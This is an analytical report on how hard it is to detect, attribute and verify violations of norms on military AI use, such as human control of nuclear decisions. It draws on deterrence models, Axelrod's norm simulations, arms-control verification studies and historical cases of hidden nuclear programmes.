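# Observability and attribution of violations as conditions for norms on AI use

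## What it takes for a violation to be seen and to carry a cost

Norms on AI use are shared standards for what governments, armed forces, companies and private people may do with artificial intelligence. Those concerning war and mass killing are new, and few are legally binding. Under these norms, for example, a human decides on the use of nuclear weapons, a human exercises judgment before a weapon kills, and nobody uses AI to help build a weapon capable of mass casualties. When someone breaks the older norms against nuclear and chemical weapons, the world notices, and governments can usually work out who did it. But an AI system can help pick a target, design a pathogen or steer a president's choice without leaving any sign that outsiders could notice. Violators who expect to stay hidden have less to lose, and it is an open question how far a norm can survive under those conditions.

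### Norms, taboos and the price of breaking them

A norm is a shared standard of what actors of a given kind may and may not do, whether or not a law contains it. Standards can differ between kinds of actors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids them to nearly all others, and a norm on AI use might likewise hold an army to one standard and a software company to another. Some norms are legal and others are social. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, the political scientist Ingvild Bode (2025) counts everything from treaties to voluntary declarations as legal norms. Social norms are understandings of appropriate conduct that people rarely write down or discuss in public.

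A taboo is a norm so strong that actors barely consider breaking it. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a history of how the nuclear taboo arose, Tannenwald (2005) locates the taboo in the belief about the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Decades without nuclear use are therefore weak evidence of a taboo on their own, since luck or fear could also have produced them. The marks of a taboo she lists include a sense of danger and an expectation of awful or unknowable consequences for whoever breaks it. The nuclear taboo also has a "bright line", because a state has either used the weapon or it has not. People came to take the prohibition for granted, which few would have guessed at the start. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get the weapons.

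In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald argue that a taboo, and not only fear of retaliation in kind, helps keep states from using nuclear and chemical weapons. They point to wars in which states held back without facing that threat. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels in the Pacific, where it would have worked very well, and did not use nuclear weapons in the first decade after 1945, when it had close to a monopoly. Price and Tannenwald also ask why governments should dread gas more than firebombing, which can kill as many people. They answer that politics and public argument set certain weapons apart, and that deterrence then worked partly because people already saw those weapons as different.

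They accept that deterrence, chance, shortages of bombs and doubts about military usefulness also played a part, and that the United States may never have faced a crisis grave enough to test the nuclear taboo properly. Still, if politics produced the taboos on nuclear and chemical weapons, it could in principle produce one on some uses of AI, even against the wishes of the strongest states. Tannenwald shows that the nuclear taboo grew despite long American resistance, because a protest movement and states without the bomb pushed for it. But both taboos concern acts that are hard to conceal, so we cannot tell from these two cases alone whether a taboo can form around an act that outsiders never see.

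Reputational cost is what a violator loses in trust, standing, support or business because others know of the violation. That knowledge is necessary but far from sufficient. An article from the US veterans' organisation American Legion (2013) contrasts the Obama administration's response to chemical attacks in Syria with that of the Reagan administration, which largely played down Iraq's use of such weapons in the 1980s, and concludes that someone has to uphold a norm when others violate it. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, add that states often have few tools for punishing a violator beyond condemnation. They also describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm to gain standing without changing its conduct. A state risks little by doing this where nobody can check.

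### Detection, attribution and AI's role

Before a violator faces consequences for breaking a norm on AI use, outsiders must detect the act or its effect, attribute it to the actor responsible, and establish whether and how an AI system contributed. Older weapons norms require only detection and attribution.

Observability is how likely all three steps are to succeed, and it can be written as a product:

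observability = P(detection) × P(attribution, given detection) × P(establishing AI's role, given both)

The reputational damage a violator should expect is the damage it would suffer if fully exposed, multiplied by observability, the chance that outsiders notice the act, identify who did it and establish that AI was involved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders are certain to notice an air strike, have a 90% chance of identifying the air force behind it, and have a 10% chance of finding out that software chose the target. Observability is then 9%. Perfect attribution would raise it only to 10%, whereas doubling the chance of establishing AI's role would raise it to 18%. Better satellites and crater forensics therefore do little for a norm when the main difficulty is establishing AI's role.

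Under imperfect monitoring, outsiders miss some violations and also sometimes mistake innocent conduct for a violation. A guilty army can easily deny that it used AI, but an army that used none may also struggle to prove it.

The table works five acts through the steps. Its entries are rough judgments about the typical case.

| Act | Detection | Attribution | Establishing AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
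| Nuclear explosion | Nearly certain | Usually possible | Not needed: the explosion is the violation |
| Nerve-agent attack | Likely, from victims and residues | Possible, though the accused may deny it | Not needed: the attack is the violation |
| Air strike on an AI-recommended target | Likely | Often possible | Hard without internal records or testimony |
| Weapon designed with AI help | Unlikely until someone finds, tests or uses the weapon | Hard before use, easier afterwards | Hard: the weapon need carry no mark of the design tool |
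| Leader's decision taken on AI advice | Likely if the decision leads to visible action | Easy: the office-holder is known | Hard unless participants or records reveal the advice |

Even with older weapons, violations are not always fully exposed. After the large chemical attack in Syria in 2013, both sides denied having used such weapons. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, took the denials as a sign of the norm's strength, because each side evidently thought it would lose its claim to be a legitimate state actor if it admitted using them. Denial is much easier when the only disputed fact is what a piece of software did than when there are bodies and residues to explain.

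The air strike shows the new step most clearly, because the first two may give little trouble. Sweijs and Romansky call it often difficult, "if not nearly impossible", to determine whether and how a military has used AI, because a weapon fitted with AI may look the same as one without it. The weapon can also switch between AI-enabled and ordinary modes, and its owner can update the software after an inspector has left. AI can enter at any stage from the first sifting of images to the final choice of action, so even someone who knows it was used may be unable to tell how much it mattered.

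In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a loitering munition (a small drone that hovers until it finds something to strike), to attack militias without human supervision in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator performs the drone's missions in full. Bode recounts that STM had earlier advertised it as having both autonomous and manual modes. The report named a weapon, a place, a month and an accused party, but outsiders still could not settle whether a person had been in control.

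Violations are harder to observe when they involve a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options, such as targets, while a person formally decides. The weapon may contain no AI, and the evidence is what a screen in a headquarters displayed and how long the officer looked at it. A leader's decision is even harder to observe. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, cites the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data. Kimball worries about the plans that support the final order as well as the order itself. A president could personally make every decision and still base them on an account of the situation that software had put together.

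When someone uses AI to design weapons, a company probably holds any trace that exists. The provider log, which is the company's record of requests to its AI model and the model's answers, may show what the user asked for. If the user ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use privately, no provider sees or logs the exchange.

### The norms now on offer

Human control of nuclear decisions has the most explicit support. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and Britain have affirmed something similar. The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), went beyond the launch decision and demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems in general. According to the United Nations, 118 states voted for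 the resolution, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) note in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

France, Britain and the United States all voted no, although they had affirmed much the same principle themselves. The United States, at least, seems to have objected to who makes the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the vote to a wider American hostility to "a global governance regime" for the technology. The norm therefore remains a set of national promises, and the General Assembly can only urge governments to publish how they carry them out.

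Many governments endorse the principle of human judgment over lethal force, but no dedicated treaty contains it. Versions of it appear in the guiding principles that a UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2019 and in an American political declaration of 2023, so Bode classes it as a soft legal norm. Efforts to make it binding stalled in Geneva on 21 November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree on negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. They gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, while the United States preferred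 voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war suffice. The parties work by consensus, so any single country can block a deal, as the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

The two leading AI powers made a looser promise the same week. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" is a broad term that covers even an officer who approves a machine's list without reading it.

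The rule against AI help with mass-casualty weapons is based on older law. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid their member states to develop such weapons by any means, including with AI. Private users encounter the rule mostly in the usage terms of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These are contract terms that the company writes and can change. It can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but the terms do not apply to someone who runs another developer's open-weight model at home.

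### Effects and processes

The older norms mostly concern an effect in the world. Tannenwald's later book *The Nuclear Taboo* counts only dropping or launching a weapon as nuclear "use", which excludes tests and threats. That definition places the violation at the moment when it is most visible. The norms on human control instead concern an internal process. Two air forces might each destroy the same kind of warehouse with the same kind of bomb, one after an officer spent an hour checking the imagery and the other after an officer accepted the top item on a ranked list within seconds. The physical damage would be the same, so any violation would lie in how the decision was made. Only a norm of this kind can be broken with no outward sign.

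The ban on mass-casualty weapons covers both visible effects and the process that leads to them. Using such a weapon has effects that others can see, and possessing one leaves stocks and equipment for inspectors to find, but asking a model for help with the design is only a process, with no outward effect of its own. Companies' usage rules also mainly govern process, in this case what a customer asks for and does with the answer, but the company itself is an outsider that can often observe it.

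Process norms have a second weakness, which better evidence would not fix. Human control comes in degrees, so there is no bright line like the one for nuclear weapons. Bode used open sources to study air defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support systems, and found people formally in charge in all three. 89 states operate air defence systems in some form, and the operator has often become a passive supervisor with a couple of seconds to approve a shot at something the system identified. People under such time pressure tend to trust the machine. Bode concludes that decades of such design choices have made a reduced form of control count as appropriate, though no one intended this.

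On that account, the norm can erode without any violation for a whistleblower to report. The inference is open to challenge because it derives a standard from what militaries build and do, and Tannenwald's distinction between belief and behaviour is a reason not to do so too quickly. An army may install a fast system and still regard hasty approval as wrong, but it would then have to say how much deliberation it expects, and the public promises rarely include that. Much of the diplomacy has also focused on autonomous weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observes that governments long discussed military AI in those terms and have turned to its wider uses mainly since 2023.

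### Rival answers

Observers disagree about whether a norm on hidden AI use can last. Some think such a norm needs its violations to be exposed. Sweijs and Romansky list verifiability, enforceability and the willingness of key states to sign up as the conditions that help a norm spread, and one on hidden AI use is hard to verify and enforce. Others would reply that people who have internalised a norm keep to it even in private. But Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues from General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against Japan that a taboo can stop restraining an individual when it conflicts with another norm.

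Exposure may harm a norm by revealing how many people already break it or how little happens to them when they do. Price's reading of Syria suggests the opposite, so the effect may depend on how others respond.

Enforcing a norm may also not require knowing whether AI was used. If a strike unlawfully kills civilians, the state that ordered it is responsible whatever software it used, so judging the strike's effects would be enough. Russia's position in Geneva relies on a version of this argument. The argument works less well for a process that is dangerous before it does any damage, such as handing part of a nuclear decision to a machine that has so far been right.

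People can also create the traces that AI use does not leave by itself. Parties to an agreement could verify one another's compliance by examining either a system's technical characteristics or how a military uses it in particular cases. Sweijs and Romansky think secrecy need not prevent this, and they cite a joint exercise in which Norway and Britain worked out how to verify the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. However, inspectors can count and seal warheads. To verify AI use, they would need a trustworthy record of what the software recommended and what the person did next, and the party that keeps such a record usually has a reason to alter it.

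## Formal models: when being seen sustains a norm and when it weakens one

A government that cares only about consequences will keep to a norm when breaking it costs more than it brings in. Let G be the gain from a violation, C the reputational cost of full exposure, and d, a and u the chances of detection, attribution and establishing AI's role, each given the steps before it. The government complies if

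G < d × a × u × C

Observability is the product d × a × u. Suppose a government would gain 10 by letting software choose targets unchecked and would lose 100 if the world found out. (The units are arbitrary, and the numbers in this and later examples are invented.) Outsiders have a 90% chance of detecting the strikes and a 90% chance of attributing them, but only a 10% chance of learning what the software did. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.1, which is less than the gain, so the government benefits from the violation. It would no longer benefit once u rose above about 0.12. Perfect detection and attribution would raise the expected loss only to 10, equal to the gain. If using the weapon were itself the violation, as with a nuclear explosion, u would be 1 and the expected loss would be 81.

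A small increase in u can therefore be enough to deter a violation, and u does not have to be high. Raising C would also work, but if u stayed at 0.1, C would have to exceed about 123. The people who want to uphold a norm rarely control C, since condemnation is often the only tool they have. The violator acts on its own estimates of d, a and u, so a government that wrongly believes its secrets are safe will break the norm even if outsiders are likely to find out.

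### Repeated dealings

Governments deal with one another again and again, so a violator may lose future cooperation as well as standing. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth v to each party in every period, compared with a world in which the norm has collapsed. A party that cheats gains g once. With probability p the others find out, and restraint ends for good. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a party values the next period relative to the present one. Losing v in every later period then costs

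δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

Cheating does not pay if g is smaller than p times this sum. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of exposure that deters:

p* = g(1 − δ)/(δv)

With δ = 0.9, v = 1 and g = 3, the future loss is 9 and p* is one third. The government in the first example, with observability of about 8%, would be far below p*. If d and a stayed at 0.9, u would have to rise to about 41% for observability to reach p*.

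The threshold rises quickly with impatience. It is 75% at δ = 0.8 and above 100% at δ = 0.7, so even certain exposure would not restrain a leader who thinks mostly about the present crisis. Delay also raises the threshold. If the violation is exposed ten periods late, through an archive or a memoir, the future loss in the original example shrinks from 9 to about 3.1, and the threshold rises to about 96%.

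### False alarms

In these calculations an innocent party is never punished, but it can be in the setting Green and Porter (1984) studied in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. A group of firms has agreed to hold back output and keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce. The price drops when a rival secretly sells more, but also when customers happen to buy less. The firms can still police themselves by all abandoning restraint for several periods whenever the price falls below a certain level, and then returning to it.

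If the threatened price war is costly enough, no firm cheats. Demand still dips from time to time, and the resulting low price sets off a price war. The firms can work out that weak demand was to blame, since cheating is unprofitable, but they have to go through with the price war even though none of them cheated. If they let a low price go unpunished, each firm would start to cheat and blame weak demand.

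False alarms also make deterrence harder. Let h be the chance that punishment follows a violation and f the chance that it follows innocent conduct. A violator adds only h − f to a risk it runs in any case, and restraint is worth less to everyone because an error will end it sooner or later. If the collapse is permanent, the condition for compliance becomes

(h − f) × δv/(1 − δ + δf) > g

With the same numbers as before and a false alarm in 10% of periods, h has to exceed about 73%, compared with 33% without false alarms. Even a group in which no one violates the norm would lose it after ten periods on average. Temporary punishments such as the cartel's preserve more cooperation but deter less.

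Outsiders who want to punish only the guilty also need to know how likely an accusation is to be right. Suppose 5% of 1,000 air strikes broke a norm on human control, and an investigator's method flags 80% of the violations and, by mistake, 10% of the other strikes. That makes 40 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the accusations are right. Catching every violation would raise the figure to just 34%, whereas halving the false alarms would raise it to 46%. If only 1% of strikes broke the norm, the original method would be right in about 7% of its accusations, so a guilty army can deny a charge more convincingly when violations are rare.

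Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a related problem with cyberattacks in mind. Several potential attackers face one defender, who receives a noisy signal about who struck and wants to retaliate only against the culprit. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, so the others can attack more freely. Baliga and colleagues show that fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but that some apparent improvements weaken it, such as detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify. The National Interest's *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* explains that a defender who keeps discovering attacks it cannot attribute worries more about hitting the wrong party and retaliates less readily, which emboldens its adversaries. A tool that could recognise an AI-designed pathogen without identifying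 the designer might have the same effect.

### Who bothers to punish

Someone also has to be willing to punish, which usually leaves the punisher worse off in some way. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a computer simulation to study this, with the chance of being seen as one of its parameters. He defined a norm's strength by how regularly people follow it and how readily they punish anyone they see breaking it, so there can hardly be a norm about conduct that nobody ever sees.

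*Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo 2005) sets out the rules of Axelrod's game in full. Twenty simulated agents take turns deciding whether to defect. Before deciding, an agent learns S, the chance that any given agent will see it defect, which the computer draws at random between 0 and 1 each time. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Each agent has two traits, boldness and vengefulness. It defects if its boldness is higher than S, and its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. The punished defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and occasional random mutations alter the traits.

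The norm against defecting nearly always collapses in this game. Agents who leave punishment to others get higher payoffs and multiply, so vengefulness dies out, and boldness rises because no one is left to punish defectors. Axelrod therefore added a "metanorm", a norm of punishing those who see a defection and don't punish it. Metapunishment, like punishment, lowers the target's payoff by 9 and the punisher's by 2, and the chance of seeing someone let a defection pass is the same S. Axelrod ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm took hold in every run.

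Nearly twenty years later, with far more computing power, Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times, for a million generations each. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

Their explanation begins with how well the norm works at first. When every agent is vengeful, defecting is worthwhile only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. The 4 is a defector's advantage over each rival, its own gain of 3 plus the rival's loss of 1. The 169 is the 171 a defector would lose if all nineteen other agents punished it, at 9 each, minus the 2 each rival would lose by punishing. So the only remaining defections are those that almost nobody sees. But an agent who sees one and doesn't punish it is just as unlikely to be noticed. Forgiving agents then do better than vengeful ones, so vengefulness declines and defecting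 becomes safe again.

The simple inequality leaves out this danger because it assumes punishment. Low observability protects people who fail to enforce a norm as well as people who break it. If a government learned through its own intelligence service that an ally had let software choose targets, and kept quiet, outsiders would be unlikely to discover either the violation or the silence.

Galan and Izquierdo also found, surprisingly, that a stronger temptation to defect can help a norm survive. When they raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm lasted in almost all runs. Agents defected a little more often and under slightly riskier conditions, which made those who failed to punish easier to catch. Norms that people regularly test may therefore be easier to maintain than norms that people break only when they are very unlikely to be seen.

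None of these outcomes is very robust. In Axelrod's version, an agent that never punishes could suffer 342 metapunishments in a round, a loss of 3,078, when the temptation payoff is only 3. Galan and Izquierdo thought this unrealistic, since people may grumble at a latecomer but rarely at colleagues who failed to complain about him. When they cut the costs of metapunishment to a tenth, the norm collapsed quickly. Changing the rule for which agents are copied also changed the results. The game is a poor guide to how long any real norm will last, and its twenty agents, which copy success, are very different from a foreign ministry. It is more useful for showing how secrecy can gradually weaken enforcement.

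### The cost of letting others look

Governments seldom let one another inspect, even though a higher chance of exposure could deter cheating on norms they value. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that this is because inspection that reveals compliance also reveals military secrets, which the inspecting side can exploit.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. Arming costs k and succeeds in any period with probability λ. The watcher notices an attempt with probability τ. A deal spares both states the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is now the value of that saving. W is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than after being found out. It has no reason to cheat in secret if

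δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλW − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward for honesty that a cheater would lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. This happens if the watcher notices the attempt or if the attempt succeeds, since Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone immediately learns of a successful one. That assumption is reasonable for a battleship, but software that improves an army's targeting could work for years without outsiders knowing. The expression in brackets would then shrink to τ, because cheating would be discovered only if the watcher noticed the attempt.

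The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. A security requirement sets a maximum. Above that maximum, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum lies above the maximum, no amount of inspection is acceptable to both sides. If inspection had no such side effect, two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because inspectors could go wherever they needed to.

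Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991 shows how severe this conflict can be. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had reason to fear the inspectors. Senior American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman conclude that the dispute contributed to the war of 2003.

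The arms control agreements that states did reach fit the same account. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count in the dockyards, but agreed no limits on armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have required, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. In the Cold War, satellites let the superpowers check compliance with the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement without inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty was harder to verify, because it covered mobile missiles that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that would detect banned missiles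 without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Military AI looks like a hard case by these criteria. Coe and Vaynman expect a capability to require more intrusive inspection when it is small, quick to deploy or hard to tell from civilian technology, so they think warships are easier to limit than cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states do not want to give up valuable civilian uses when they restrict military ones. A norm on human control is even harder to verify, because to learn whether an officer really examined a recommended target, an inspector would need to see what happens inside a headquarters during operations, where almost everything else is secret.

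Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that AI could make verification more effective and still deter states from an agreement if the inspected side cannot tell what else the system is collecting. A third party that reported only whether a state complied would avoid this problem in principle, provided both sides trusted it, and engineers are trying to build equipment with similar limits on what it reveals. Politics can also change how much risk governments accept. Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that leadership changes and social unrest sometimes make a deal possible because rivals no longer know what to expect from each other. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deceit accept the risk of intensive verification.

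### When exposure weakens a norm

In the arguments so far, exposure is good for a norm, even if it is expensive or unreliable. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz took the opposite view in a 1968 essay on what he called the preventive effect of ignorance. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, in *"The Preventive Effect of Ignorance" on the Compliance with Social Norms*, divide his hypothesis into two parts: people underestimate how often others break norms, and this ignorance stabilises the norms. If someone revealed every case of tax evasion, fare dodging, bribery and adultery, the norms against them might lose legitimacy and eventually collapse. Enforcement would also become harder, since a society can punish a few known offenders but not half its members.

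Groeber and Rauhut (2009), in *Does ignorance promote norm compliance?*, describe studies in which people infer others' beliefs from their public behavior. A norm that most people privately dislike can survive because each of them thinks the rest approve of it. Some people who privately doubt the norm punish violators to appear sincere, which puts pressure on everyone else.

In the first inequality, exposure raises observability but may lower C, because a violator loses less standing when many others are known to break the norm too. Suppose C is 100 when nobody is known to break the norm and falls by 2 for every percentage point of armies that outsiders know to be breaking it. The table shows what an army should then expect to lose by violating the norm.

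| Armies that break the norm | Chance of exposure | Armies known to break it | Cost if exposed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 10% | 80 | 20 |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 60 | 30 |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 80 | 80 |

When 40% of armies secretly break the norm, raising the chance of exposure from a quarter to a half strengthens deterrence, but full exposure cancels the improvement. When only 10% break it, full exposure deters violation strongly. The example leaves out that deterrence would reduce the number of violators over time. Even so, it shows why Popitz and the defenders of transparency can both be right about different norms, since the effect of exposure depends largely on how many actors are already breaking the norm.

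Whether being seen helps or harms a norm may also depend on who enforces it. Groeber and Rauhut modelled inspectors who earn a reward for each violator they catch. If the inspectors believe that hidden violations are rare, they search less hard, more violators escape, and others notice that the risk has fallen. In this model, violations always fall when inspectors become more suspicious, and in most cases they also fall when potential violators become more suspicious. They conclude that ignorance of violations helps a norm when members of a group enforce it themselves and harms it when rewarded outsiders do. States mostly police one another, so norms on military AI are closer to Popitz's case. A company that screens customers for misuse is closer to the inspector, although it gains little by catching a paying customer.

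### The enforcer's choice to keep quiet

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) applies related ideas from sociology to relations between states. It describes two ways in which exposing a violation can do harm. In the first, pessimism, a state learns that violations are widespread and decides that breaking the norm is less disgraceful than it had thought. In the second, threat, a state learns of a rival's dangerous violation and breaks the norm itself in self-defence. If the violation involves a weapon, a neighbour would have reason to fear it, while a distant country might react to the bad example.

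Their model has three states: A, B and an enforcer with good intelligence. A decides whether to violate the norm. The enforcer sees what A did, but B does not. The enforcer can publish its evidence, which forces A to back down or face punishment, or hide it, which slightly lowers the enforcer's payoff. B then decides whether to violate the norm too. The enforcer wants as few violations as possible, so it publishes if publicity would make A back down or if B would behave the same way regardless. It hides the evidence only if A would not back down and B would violate the norm only if it learned of A's violation.

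Carnegie and Carson tested this prediction on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes that were active after the norm against proliferation emerged in the late 1960s. The United States was the enforcer, and declassified documents showed what its officials knew and expected.

| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
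| High risk that others follow | Publicised: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Israel is the fullest example of concealment. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make it give the weapon up. Officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection and later their own weapons. They also worried that more distant countries would lose confidence in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty, and West Germany's chancellor did cite Israel's possible arsenal as a factor in his country's nuclear choices. Kissinger wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited in September, the two governments agreed to keep Israel's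 status hidden. Israel would not test or declare a weapon, and Nixon probably promised in return not to press it to disarm. *The New York Times* reported the arsenal in 1970, but American officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain to keep other countries from seeking their own weapons.

American officials did not expect Brazil to yield to pressure either. But its most likely imitator was Argentina, and the two countries had been discussing their nuclear plans, so the risk that Brazil's programme would set off others seemed moderate, and the United States publicised it. South Korea's neighbours might well have reacted to a bomb, but the country depended on American trade, loans and military protection, and American officials expected pressure to work. They warned potential nuclear suppliers and arranged leaks to newspapers. South Korea suspended its weapons programme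 in December 1976.

All 13 cases fit the prediction, although Carnegie and Carson admit that Pakistan's also fits other explanations. They consider whether the United States was simply shielding its friends, but note that it also hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies. Fear of looking weak does not explain the pattern either, because the United States exposed Brazil and Argentina without expecting to stop them. But Carnegie and Carson define publicity broadly enough to include confidential warnings to other governments, so South Korea counts as a publicised case even though Washington avoided criticising it officially. The documents are also evidence of what officials believed, and the officials may have been wrong. We cannot observe what Egypt or West Germany would have done if the United States had publicly exposed Israel's programme.

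Carnegie and Carson concede that concealment can damage the norm it protects. Once other states know that the enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them, and they may arm themselves against programmes that do not exist. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal every violation, because it will be tempted to break the promise whenever one looks irreversible and likely to spread to other states. Iraq's hidden programme came to light after the Gulf War, and Carnegie and Carson find it plausible that fear of this damage to the norm helped persuade states to give the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, stronger powers.

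Some critics see this silence as less strategic. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government avoids calling out its opponents' non-compliance to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, concealment mainly rewards cheating. This is a fair worry about the model too, since a state that expects the enforcer to cover for it has less reason to comply.

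A state can share evidence of a violation confidentially with an international body instead of staying silent or making a public accusation. According to a review, *Briefly Noted* (2021), Carnegie and Carson found in their later book *Secrets in Global Governance* that systems for protecting sensitive information can increase an organisation's power to punish rule-breakers, because states share more when they do not fear leaks. Open disclosure can prompt violators to destroy evidence, as Serb forces did with mass graves in Bosnia after Germany released surveillance photographs of them. But confidential channels favour whoever has the most intelligence to share. The United States supplies more than anyone else to the atomic energy agency, which has scrutinised Iran more closely than American allies such as Pakistan.

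Hidden AI use would change this calculation. In Carnegie and Carson's model, concealment works only if B trusts A enough to hold back when it hears nothing. If B already suspects A and would arm in response, it arms without waiting for proof. Outsiders can hardly ever see whether a rival relies on software in nuclear planning, for example, so hearing nothing is weak evidence of restraint. A mistrustful government may assume the worst and hand over more decisions to machines. Publishing a violation would then do less additional harm, because rivals had already assumed it. Reliable evidence that a state was keeping to the norm would be more valuable.

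### Norms that need no watcher

People also keep to norms without working out the odds of discovery. Political scientists speak of a logic of appropriateness, in which people ask what someone in their position ought to do and do not weigh up what each option would bring them. Groeber and Rauhut leave some room for this by giving each person a moral cost of breaking the norm. With m for that cost, the first inequality becomes

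G < d × a × u × C + m

In the opening example, the expected cost fell 1.9 short of the gain, so a moral cost of m = 2 would be enough to secure compliance. A small moral cost can therefore make up for a small gap in observability. If outsiders had no chance of establishing AI's role, however, m would have to exceed the full gain of 10.

Others would object to including conscience in the sum at all. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) contrasts the economist's habit of weighing the consequences of a violation with the idea that a norm simply obliges. An officer who thinks it wrong to approve a strike without reading the file does not change her mind because the gain from doing so has risen from 10 to 12. If enough people in the chain of command think like her, the norm may hold even where nobody outside could check.

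It is less certain whether such people keep following a norm when others break it. Engel's *Crime as Conditional Rule Violation* reports an experiment in which participants followed arbitrary and costly rules without enforcement, but broke them more often once they learned that their peers did. This is close to what Popitz feared, and laboratory researchers have tested his hypothesis directly.

The models cannot establish how large m is for the officers and officials who use military AI, or whether it persists in an organisation that rewards speed. Groeber and Rauhut assign moral costs at random and keep them fixed, so their model cannot show how people acquire or lose them. The models also cannot establish how steeply C falls as known violations accumulate. The table above uses an assumed slope of 2 points for every percentage point, and with a gentler slope full exposure would have been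 the best policy in every row.

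## Experiments and surveys on compliance when others cannot see

Laboratory experiments can measure some of the behavior assumed in the models, such as how readily people punish on weak evidence and how many behave well when they have an excuse not to. Most participants are students playing for small sums, so the results are a limited guide to how governments behave.

### Punishing on weak evidence

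In a public goods game, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund pays out more than the group puts in and benefits everyone equally, so the group does best when all contribute everything, but each member earns most by contributing nothing. In some versions, members can pay to reduce one another's earnings. This option usually keeps contributions high when members know exactly what the others gave.

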